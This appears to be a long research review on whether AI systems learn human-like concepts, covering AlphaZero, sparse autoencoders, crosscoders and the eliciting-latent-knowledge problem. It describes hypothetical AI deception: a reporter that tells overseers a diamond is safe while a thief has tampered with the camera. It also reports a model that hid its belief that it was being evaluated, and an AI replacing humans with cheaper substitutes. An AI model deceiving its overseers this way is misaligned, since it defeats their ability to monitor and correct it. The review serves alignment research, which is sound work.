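In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoked Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which later allowed White to give up the queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

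Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. The way AlphaZero combined these ideas surprised the grandmasters, and one of them called it "not natural". The concepts can be taught through example puzzles, but Schut and colleagues find it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common.

The grandmasters' gains are good evidence that they learned something, but weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts. Only four took part, and the lesson may have encouraged them to look for counterintuitive moves in general. Unlike the student network, they had no comparison group that studied random positions.

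The method also selects for mild cases. It finds only concepts that a single weighted sum can express, and it discards those that the student could not learn from examples. Most of the discarded candidates were probably noise or applied to only one position, but some may have been unwieldy concepts. The student and teacher also shared AlphaZero's architecture, so a concept could pass this step because it suited that architecture.

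Schut and colleagues suggest that the new concepts arose from differences in habits and goals. People learn general principles, such as the value of each piece, and tend to apply them too widely. They also play to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, while AlphaZero looks for the best move. Neither explanation involves architecture, but the study could not rule out architecture as a cause because it did not look for the same concepts in a program built differently. If a transformer trained by self-play also had them, they would more likely reflect chess itself than AlphaZero's architecture.

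*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level, but looked only for known human concepts. The model's early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, which fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. The paper describes this as a drift towards alien representations. But the deeper layers also turn an evaluation of the position into a choice of move, so the human concepts may still be there in a form that is harder to read.

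### Will more capable systems think in human terms?

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use, and that those thoughts would very likely translate badly into human terms even if researchers could see them. In a 2024 exchange with Wentworth, he expected some match between human and AI concepts used only to predict the natural world, such as electrons. He expected less for concepts about actions, and least for those that involve the AI's own workings. For example, an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand", because what is easy depends on the mind that does the understanding.

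Wentworth's reply relies on the theorem about natural latents, which says that an AI and a person who make the same predictions must both contain them. He also expects that people will be able to use most of an AI's unfamiliar concepts, at least until AIs have enough computing power for concepts too large to fit in a human brain.

Wentworth and Yudkowsky agree more than it seems about electrons and trees. The theorem supports Wentworth less on a concept like "easy to understand", since people and AIs may need it to predict different things. It also does not show that human concepts are natural latents. AlphaZero's new concepts are about what to do, where Yudkowsky expects a mismatch, but the grandmasters' progress suggests that the mismatch can be mild. Architecture matters to this dispute mainly for concepts about the mind itself. On other concepts, they disagree about how far the world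 determines a predictor's concepts.

A third view is that a system's concepts become more human-like as its abilities approach ours and less so afterwards. In a chart by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, very simple models are easy to understand, weak networks use confused concepts, stronger ones use clearer concepts, and systems beyond human level may use concepts that people don't have. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives reasons to expect this last stage. There may be many good ways to divide up reality, alien concepts may be more useful for hard problems, and the true structure of the world may be unlike the human picture of it.

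According to the essay, only some concepts should become less human-like. There may be no better way to recognize a dog than by the features people use, so concepts of everyday objects should stay human-like. Physics is different because people keep replacing its concepts with better ones. People also invent concepts for a purpose, such as the pawn in chess, which nobody would need without the game. An advanced AI could invent many such concepts for its own activities.

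Evidence on this curve is thin. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) compared vision transformers with human judgments of distorted photographs. Larger models matched people less well, and more varied training images made little difference. But judging how bad a distortion looks is different from having a concept such as "dog". The large networks that Pajot and colleagues tested on geometric shapes also came closer to people as their training sets grew. Neither study provides much evidence about systems beyond human level. The view is mostly about capability, though architecture could affect how soon a system leaves the confused stage.

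On a fourth view, today's networks resemble people because people made their data. Photographs show objects people found worth photographing, at sizes people can see, and text directly records the distinctions people make. Adding satellite images and medical scans widens the range, but people still designed the instruments and chose what to record. On this view, networks share concepts of the human-scale world as people have measured it, and data from different senses or at a different scale could lead to other concepts.

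AlphaZero is a partial counterexample, because it developed many human chess concepts without training on human games. But people invented chess, and its board and rules give every player the same small environment. Human-made data can also produce concepts people don't share, since photographs contain patterns that people can't see but networks use. A better test would train several architectures on unsorted, unlabelled measurements at a scale people can't perceive, then check whether the networks' shared concepts match those that scientists use.

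## What follows for interpretability?

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network's internal activity means. Their tools take a lot of resources to build, so they would like tools made for one model to work on others. Many features seem to carry over, even between a transformer and a state space model. But the tools that detect them usually need refitting, sometimes even between two models with the same architecture.

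### Concepts, locations and algorithms

Suppose a researcher finds a direction (a particular weighted mix of units) in the sixth layer of a language model that is active whenever the text quotes a law. If a second model also has a feature for quoted laws, the concept carries over. If that feature lies in the same layer and direction, its location carries over too. If the second model computes and uses the feature in the same way, the algorithm also carries over.

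If two models share only a concept, a researcher knows what to look for in the second model but has to find it again. Reusing a detector from the first model also requires the concept to be in the same location, and explaining why a model wrote something requires knowing the algorithm it used. The natural abstractions hypothesis is mainly about concepts, so it could be true even if every existing detector failed on the next model.

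### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single units rarely have a clear meaning, because a network can represent more features than it has units. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the features by rewriting a layer's activity on each token as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.

1. Take the layer's activity h, a list of perhaps 512 numbers.
2. Compute the strength of every feature, z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc). Each feature has its own row of weights in W_enc, which acts as a detector. The function σ sets weak results to zero, which leaves perhaps 64 of 16,000 features active.
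3. Rebuild the activity as ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each feature has a direction, a column of W_dec, and the sum adds the directions in proportion to their strengths.
4. Adjust the weights W and the constants b to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖² + α·R(z), where R(z) is a penalty for using many features and α sets its importance. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

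The researcher then reads the passages where a feature is most active and gives it a label.

### The same method run twice

Two dictionaries can differ even when they are trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on one model with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its detector and direction both matched those of the same single feature in the other dictionary, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

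The two dictionaries shared 42% of their 32,768 features for Pythia-160M, a small transformer, and 30% of their 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in no other. Some of these had clear meanings, so any single run probably misses real features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a complete list of the features it uses.

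This appears to count against the claim that usable concepts are roughly discrete, but the unstable features seem to matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On a looser test that compared only directions, an average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The features that almost never reappeared responded mostly to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them hardly affected GPT-2's predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable features harmed them much more.

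The unstable features also covered much the same region of activity in every run. To see how this can happen, suppose three arrows in a plane are 120 degrees apart, so that adding them in the right positive amounts can reach any point. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives a set that works just as well, but each new arrow has a cosine of only 0.5 with the nearest old one. A matching test would find no shared features, although both sets describe the same plane. In this example, the network determines the plane but not which arrows training happens to find.

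### The same features in different places

A dictionary can also fail on another model because the same features point in different directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m that differed in their random initializations. In most layers, a dictionary trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than guessing the average would. After McCann used one batch of text to fit a single rotation between the two copies, the same dictionary explained 85% to 99% of the variance, depending on the layer. The rotations looked random, so without the fitted rotation, a feature's direction in one copy gives no clue to its direction in another.

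Location can also change during training. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the same work, McCann compares an early and a late checkpoint of one copy. A dictionary made for one checkpoint failed on the other, but a rotation raised the explained variance to 73%. This test covered only one layer of one model.

The usual similarity score did not reveal these failures. The best-matching directions in two copies' dictionaries had an average cosine above 0.9, which is odd if a random rotation separates the copies. Perhaps the dictionaries started from the same random weights and stayed close to them. Paulo and Belrose suspect that shared starting weights inflated an earlier comparison of published dictionaries. Running a dictionary on the new model is a safer test than comparing its entries with another dictionary's.

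The algorithm seems to carry over less well than the features. McCann also trained copies of a tiny transformer to check brackets and measured how much removing each component hurt performance. After alignment, the effects in one copy correlated with those in another at only 0.52 to 0.69. The copies had learned the same task but distributed it differently across their components.

### A transformer and a state space model

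Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, measured how much of the mismatch between two models comes from architecture. They compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, a model of similar size trained on the same text and tokens. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models, then matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activity correlated best with it across a million tokens. They repeated the search in other dictionaries to get baselines.

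| Where they looked for a match | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same Pythia, autoencoders trained again | 0.806 |
| Another Pythia with a different random start | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random dictionaries | below 0.2 |

Retraining the autoencoders lowers the feature match by 0.194 from a perfect match. Retraining the model from a new random start lowers it by a further 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.044 more. For over 60% of the features, the match in Mamba was within 0.05 of the match in the second Pythia model.

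Most of the best matches were simple features, such as one for a particular token. Abstract features matched less well, partly because two features with the same theme can activate most strongly on different examples. One Pythia feature for kinds of written works had a correlation of about 0.36 with a Mamba feature for words about books, videos and events. Features with correlations below 0.2 mostly had no clear meaning. Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that belonged to only one architecture, which is good evidence for the natural abstractions hypothesis. But they point out that autoencoders find only some of a model's features, and architectures may differ in the rare features that autoencoders miss.

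The 99.98% figure in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* adds little to this. The study scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which either is. It called a pair aligned if it scored above 0.35, a threshold chosen after seeing the results, and the best pair reached only 0.41. At 0.35, two features that are each active on 100 tokens share only about 52 of them. The study had no random baseline, and Pythia's dictionary was more than twice the size of Mamba's, which gave each Mamba feature more chances of a match.

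Wang and colleagues also compared how a transformer and Mamba complete repeated phrases. If a text mentions Ada Lovelace and later repeats "Ada", both models tend to predict "Lovelace". In the transformer, one attention head marks "Lovelace" as the word that followed "Ada". At the second "Ada", another head finds that mark and copies the word. Mamba combines the two neighbouring words, writes them into its memory, and retrieves "Lovelace" from there at the second "Ada". The two algorithms are broadly the same, but Mamba writes the pair one token late, at the word after "Lovelace". A researcher who looked for it at "Lovelace", as in a transformer, would miss it.

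### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids the need to match two dictionaries by learning a single one for both models.

1. Run the same text through models A and B and record the activity of a layer in each, x^A and x^B.
2. Compute one strength f_i for each feature i from both activities together.
3. Rebuild each activity with that model's own directions, x̂^A = Σ f_i d_i^A and x̂^B = Σ f_i d_i^B.
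4. Train the crosscoder to reduce both reconstruction errors while using few features.
5. Compare the lengths of d_i^A and d_i^B. Similar lengths suggest a shared feature, and a length near zero suggests that only the other model has it.

Since each model has its own directions, a feature can count as shared wherever it lies in the two networks.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, applied this to an ordinary "dense" transformer and a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. Both models had five layers and were trained on the same billion tokens. The crosscoder found 18,940 shared features (82%), 3,226 in the dense model only and 910 in the mixture of experts only. The groups had no clear gap between them, so the counts depend on the cut-offs. They also did not compare two dense models, so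 it is unknown how much of the difference is due to architecture.

Chaudhari and colleagues' first crosscoder labelled many features as shared although their directions in the two models were almost unrelated. The team took this to mean that the crosscoder overstated the overlap. McCann's result suggests another explanation, because if separately trained models differ by a random rotation, even a truly shared feature will have unrelated directions in each.

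Crosscoders favour shared features because one shared feature can reduce the reconstruction errors of both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. It compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, which the researchers had not expected.

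These models are all transformers, and such features probably reflect training data and fine-tuning more than architecture, though Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about their origin. They also found that most of the exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The Party feature appeared in every repeat of the training, but some of the others did not. Even when a feature is exclusive to one model, the other may still have the concept. Llama can represent the Party's positions without having one direction that matches Qwen's.

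### Moving a state from one model to another

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, August 2026) tested whether one model can use another's activations directly. The study used the transformers Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5-base. In the first three, each word can attend only to earlier words, while in the part of FLAN-T5 studied, each word can attend to both earlier and later words.

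The first experiment measured how similarly each model represents the two words in 12 related pairs (like "doctor" and "hospital") and 12 near-synonym pairs (like "doctor" and "physician"). Related words were closer than chance at every tested layer in Qwen2 and Mistral. The effect was borderline in most layers of Phi-3 and appeared only at the first and last layers in FLAN-T5. Near-synonyms were reliably closer only in Mistral. This suggests that much of the structure reflects which words occur together in text rather than shared meaning. But with only 12 pairs of each kind, the test could easily have missed a weaker effect.

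In the second experiment, Cárdenas Piepereit trained small networks to convert one model's middle-layer activity into another's. A conversion succeeded if the result was closer to the target model's own activity for the same question than to its activity for any of the 19 others. This happened 45% to 50% of the time between the three similar models, and 5% of the time, which is chance, from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5.

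The third experiment inserted the converted activity into the target model as it generated text. When the activity was converted from Qwen2 to Phi-3, the resulting text was closest to the right question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the inserted activity came from a different question. Insertion into Mistral never worked, from either source model. Even the successful trials matched the question only loosely. For example, when the inserted activity came from a question asking for the square of 9, Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle.

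Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that convergence is "real but architecture-conditioned", but the evidence that it depends on architecture is weak. FLAN-T5 is a single model that also differs from the others in its training objective, and it stood out on CKA but not on neighbour overlap. The failures with Mistral can't be due to the direction of attention, which Mistral shares with Phi-3. The study does show that two models can have similar representations without one being able to use the other's.

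### Reuse, re-fit or start again

Researchers can safely reuse a dictionary or detector directly only on the model it was made for. They can easily check whether a dictionary transfers by running it on the new model and measuring how much variance it explains. But knowledge about concepts, such as a list of features to look for and the texts that activate them, carries over without refitting.

Re-fitting is the sensible first attempt for models from the same family. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) trained a linear map, plus a constant shift, between a small model and a larger one. Moving a dictionary from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B doubled the unexplained variance, from 21% to 42%, so the map alone was not enough. But on a pair of Pythia models, starting from a moved dictionary cut the computation needed to train a new one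 by 30% to 50%. Features of sentence structure moved fairly evenly, while features of meaning tended to move either well or badly, so each important feature of meaning needs its own check.

None of these studies moved a dictionary from a transformer to Mamba, but the close matches that Wang and colleagues found make it worth trying to re-fit one. If the natural abstractions hypothesis is right, re-fitting should often succeed, because the two networks would contain the same concepts in different coordinates.

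Starting again is better when a fitted map fails on new text, as it did for FLAN-T5. It is also safer for the layers after a model's decision point, where similarity between models drops sharply, and for tasks, like parity, where architectures learn different variables. An algorithm always needs a new test, in which the researcher changes the feature and checks that the output changes as expected.

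Usama and Chang show why that test matters. They trained classifiers to predict from one model's activity whether its answer would be correct, then applied them to other models. The classifiers were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. But removing the signal from a model's activity changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers, so a classifier can transfer between models and still detect something that the model hardly uses.

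### New words for machine concepts

Even with a perfect dictionary, we would still have to name its entries. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines have different concepts, and argue that people will need new words for some of them. A good new word should be general enough to use in many contexts and specific enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied.

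People already have the concepts of length and variety, so these examples show that a new word can convey a human concept to a machine. Conveying a machine's concept to people is harder. AlphaZero's chess concepts would be good candidates for naming, since grandmasters could learn from examples of them but Schut and colleagues struggled to say what the examples had in common. A name would make such a concept easier to discuss, though players would still need the examples to learn it. People could not recognize an unwieldy concept, such as a pattern of 3,072 plus and minus signs, even if it had a name.

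A concept is also worth naming only if it is stable. A feature that appears in one training run of an autoencoder but not in the next may be an artifact of the method, so researchers should check that it reappears before coining a word for it. If the natural abstractions hypothesis is right, a fairly small set of new words should work for many models, but if concepts depend on architecture, each new design will need its own set.

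## What follows for locating human concepts in an AI's world model?

Even if an AI's world model contains the concepts people use, someone still has to find them there, a problem researchers call ontology identification. An obvious approach is to train the AI to answer questions about what it knows, but it may instead learn to tell people what they would have believed anyway. The outcome depends partly on which behavior is simpler for the network, so architecture can affect it.

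### A vault, a camera and two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary building that protects a diamond to illustrate the problem. An AI runs the building's locks, sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI carries out the actions whose predicted footage people like best.

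Some plans might let a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage would still show a diamond. But the predictor can only predict that footage correctly by accounting for the photograph, so its internal activity must reflect the tampering somehow.

Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would fit those cases equally well.

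- The direct translator works out the answer from the predictor's own variables. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points occupied by the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault.
- The human simulator looks only at the actions and the footage, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The two reporters give different answers only when a plan would fool a person. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, and the simulator reports that it is safe. This is a case of free extrapolation, like parity on strings with unusually many ones, so more training answers of the same kind don't help distinguish the two.

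Better labels help only up to a point. Someone who planned the tampering could label the result correctly, even in cases that would fool other people. But a reporter that simulated a person who checks for every trick known to humans would fit all of these labels and still miss a trick that relied on undiscovered physics.

### How architecture can decide between them

Whether simplicity favours the translator depends on how the predictor represents the world. The translator needs only the definitions of a few human concepts in the predictor's terms, but the length of those definitions varies with the representation. The simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, but its length hardly depends on the representation because it uses little of the predictor's activity.

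Suppose two networks, A and B, have different architectures but make the same predictions. The table uses invented numbers to show how many bits it takes to describe each reporter in each network's own terms.

| Network | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 7,500 |
| B | 9,000 | 7,000 |

The translator is 1,500 bits shorter than the simulator in A and 2,000 bits longer in B. A learner that gives each reporter a starting probability of 2^(−length) would favour the translator by 2^1,500 to one in A, and the simulator by 2^2,000 to one in B. Both reporters fit every training answer, so the data never change these odds. With the same training data, the learner would therefore give truthful answers in A and repeat human misjudgments in B. Real training follows a rule like this only roughly, but a much smaller difference in length could be enough to determine which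 reporter it produces.

The invariance theorem doesn't limit the difference, because it covers one object described in two languages, and these translators are different objects, one reading A's activity and the other reading B's. There is still a limit, because a translator for B can map B's activity into A's and then use A's translator. If A's translator also takes 6,000 bits in B's terms, and the map takes 800, then B needs at most 6,800 bits for a translator, which is less than the simulator's 7,000. In this setting, the natural abstractions hypothesis is the claim that such maps are short. *Evaluate the extent to which large language models have natural abstractions*, a research proposal, similarly argues that the hypothesis would limit how hard translation can be.

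Some differences between networks don't lengthen the translator needed to find human concepts in them. In McCann's copies of one transformer, the same feature pointed in unrelated directions, but a linear readout needs one weight per unit whatever the direction. The translator gets longer when a concept has no direction of its own, like the last digits of numbers in the LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained.

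Wrong labels also matter, because the simulator reproduces people's mistakes and the translator doesn't. If network A's translator gives each wrong label a probability of one in a thousand, each one reduces the translator's lead by about 10 bits. 150 wrong labels would then cancel its lead of 1,500 bits, even if there are a million correct labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for the few labels with an unusually large influence on the reporter, and then checking or discarding them.

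The simulator may have a further advantage if the predictor already contains a model of people, since the reporter could reuse it. Language models seem especially likely to contain such a model because they learn by predicting what people write. Christiano and colleagues leave this possibility aside because they think training can favor the simulator without it.

### When the concept is easy to read

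If the diamond's position is a natural latent and the predictor's predictions match people's, the theorem about natural latents guarantees that the predictor's activity determines the position. In the most favourable case, the position also lies along a single direction in that activity. The translation then needs little computation, and a modest number of labelled examples should be enough to find it.

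The hard part is knowing whether a direction is the right one. A predictor that can predict the footage also has the information to work out what viewers will believe. If that belief has its own direction, it agrees with the right one on every case that people can label. The theorem can't be used to distinguish the two, because it is only about which information the activity contains, and the activity contains both.

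One remedy is to penalize a reporter for relying on late results in the predictor's computation, since the predictor presumably computes what happens to the diamond before it computes the footage. Christiano and colleagues, who proposed this idea, also give a counterexample. A thief first rigs the camera, and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, viewers are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe is not yet certain. A reporter that benefits from answering early could learn to answer "safe" at that point.

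If they had to deal with the problem in practice, they would train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any reported tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm when a person would see nothing wrong is probably not simulating a person. The bit counts above are a reason to vary the architecture as well as the training, since a bias towards simulation in one architecture might be absent in another.

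Independent checks are another remedy. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into plain language. The tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and the auditors corroborated their findings with other methods. Such checks need repeating because an AI might develop new conceptual structures that break a translator that used to work, a possibility raised in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*

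### When the concept is a complicated function

A predictor can also contain all the information about the diamond in a form that takes a long calculation to extract. The theorem still holds, but it puts no limit on the length of the calculation.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. In their example, the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 and think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or stay put. To answer questions about an object, the translator needs its exact pattern of cells, so the translator's length grows in proportion to the object's size. The simulator needs only the object's typical behaviour. The pattern of a million-cell object could take up to a million bits to specify, but "it moves diagonally,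 one square at a time" is no longer than it would be for a five-cell object. Above some size, the simulator is shorter than the translator, so penalising the reporter's length makes the problem worse.

Penalizing computing time is more promising, because the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to go through a person's reasoning from the beginning. This only helps if the training questions require difficult reasoning, and in a large enough predictor, looking up the answer could still take longer than imitating a person.

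Researchers can also compare a reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose an innocent-looking action helps the AI tamper with the camera, and the predictor understands this but people don't. After this action, the diamond looks safe about half the time, because of tampering in 49% of cases and because the vault stopped the thief in 1%. People think the two explanations are equally likely, so the simulator reports tampering in a quarter of all cases and a successful defence in another quarter, but almost never both. This is suspicious because, if the two were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. However, a more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to hide the pattern, and Christiano and colleagues could not show that this would take more work than translating.

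The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge") reviews proposals from a later contest, including rewarding reporters whose answers vary more when the predictor's state changes. This should favour the translator, because the simulator ignores most of that state. But a reporter could also use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible, so its answers would vary without being more accurate. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

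Changing the predictor's architecture is a different kind of remedy because it tries to make the concept easy to read in the first place. *Evaluate the extent to which large language models have natural abstractions* calls for work on such changes and for small experiments on whether simulators win in practice. The residual connections that Fu and colleagues added to their LSTM partly had this effect, but the researchers knew which concept to look for and could check the answers. Researchers would have neither advantage with a diamond that a thief may have replaced with a convincing fake.

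### When the concept is missing

The theorem implies that if a predictor predicts some parts of the world as well as people do, it must have any natural latent between those parts. So if a human concept really is missing from the predictor, either the concept is not a natural latent or it concerns something the predictor doesn't have to predict.

The predictor in the vault example doesn't always need to represent where the diamond is. Suppose a thief permanently replaces the camera's signal with a recording. Nothing on the camera then depends on the diamond's location, so a predictor that learned only from footage could drop the diamond from its model and still predict the footage perfectly, even though people care about what is in the vault. The predictor would have to represent the switch to a recording, and a reporter that mentioned the switch would give people enough reason to reject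 the plan. Extra sensors would force the predictor to represent more of the building, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than a capable AI can find ways around them.

An AI's world model can also lack a human concept because people are wrong. Suppose people attribute flu to miasma, or bad air, while the AI attributes it to viruses. Christiano and colleagues think that if ten guests caught flu at a party, a good reporter should still confirm that miasma was present, because something real caused the pattern that people use the word for. If someone had instead poisoned the guests one by one, the reporter should not confirm it, because the poisoning only happened to produce the same pattern.

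People could instead learn the AI's concepts. One proposal is to search for the changes to people's own model of the world that would most improve its predictions. But the best model might not include anything like "diamond". People would then have excellent predictions but still face the original problem of finding the diamond in a model they don't understand.

Wentworth's 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes what would follow if human concepts had no usable translation into an AI's concepts, perhaps because the translation was too long to fit inside the AI. The AI could not reliably follow instructions, because it could not represent what the words meant. If it had the goal of keeping humans around, that goal would involve its own notion of "humans", and it might replace people with something that fitted the notion but took fewer resources. Wentworth gives about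 a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right that AIs will have concepts this alien.

One reply to the post is that such an AI couldn't use human science either, and would have to work out physics from scratch, which takes experiments and time. I find this fairly convincing for systems that learn from human text. A model that predicts how people use the word "diamond" must have something that corresponds to their concept. But a model of how people use the word is also most of what a human simulator needs, so it doesn't guarantee that the AI will apply the word correctly when people would be fooled.

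### Are human values among the natural concepts?

A diamond is a simple physical object, but to direct an AI by human values, people would also have to find those values in its world model.

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* gives maybe a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, will contain a simple embedding of human values. A simple embedding might be a single direction in the network's activity. He reasons that "human" is a natural abstraction just as "tree" is, and that humans have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. Values would then be part of the information that the concept "human" summarizes. He says the largest part of his doubt is about how to treat such properties.

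Wentworth later described this figure differently. In a comment, he said the claim was about the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, and raised his estimate for these to at least 85%. He was less certain that values themselves are a natural abstraction, and saw the large differences in values between cultures as the main kind of argument against it. The original post does say "human values", so he seems to have become more confident about the inputs and less confident about the values.

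Wentworth was always much less optimistic that an AI would use the simple embedding of human values than that the embedding exists. Consider further training a network that contains human values on data about what people want. If the data come from people pressing approval buttons, for example, the network could learn to model either the values or the button-pressing. This is again the choice between the translator and the simulator. Wentworth gives a 10–20% chance that the training works if the simple embedding exists, or about 10% overall.

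Wentworth's hope relies on data good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal the details of how the data was produced, while Christiano and colleagues want labels with almost no errors. The two views may be compatible, because a simulator can predict systematic mistakes more easily than a translator can, but has no such advantage with random noise. However, human judgments contain plenty of systematic mistakes, and Wentworth concedes that the data he needs may not exist.

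In his 2024 exchange with Wentworth, Yudkowsky said he expects AI and human concepts to match worst where they depend on a mind's own workings, and he counted human values among these. Many values concern people's own feelings, such as pain and delight. One reply in the same discussion was that facts about what goes on inside people are still facts about the world. In principle, an AI could learn what an alien species values, or finds easy to understand, without sharing any of it. Another commenter argued that an AI that has to predict people will represent their values because people behave roughly as if they pursue goals.

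A sceptic replied that people's behaviour often contradicts the values they profess, so there may be no coherent set of values to represent. The response was that professed values also help to predict what people do, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps a teacher predict students' mistakes. This is a good argument that an AI will represent something close to human values. It doesn't show that the AI will have one simple embedding of them, since professed values, behaviour and what people would want after more thought could all be separate variables.

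Christiano and colleagues ask for much less. They think it may be enough to get true answers to plain questions, such as whether people are alive, healthy and in control of their lives, as long as AI systems keep people safe while people work out what they want. On this plan, an AI needs only ordinary concepts of the sort Wentworth calls inputs, and doesn't need to represent human values in any convenient form. The plan still has a gap, because a carefully chosen advertisement could change what someone wants without changing any of those answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing that person with versions of them who might have seen other advertisements, and being suspicious of a conclusion that only one version reaches.
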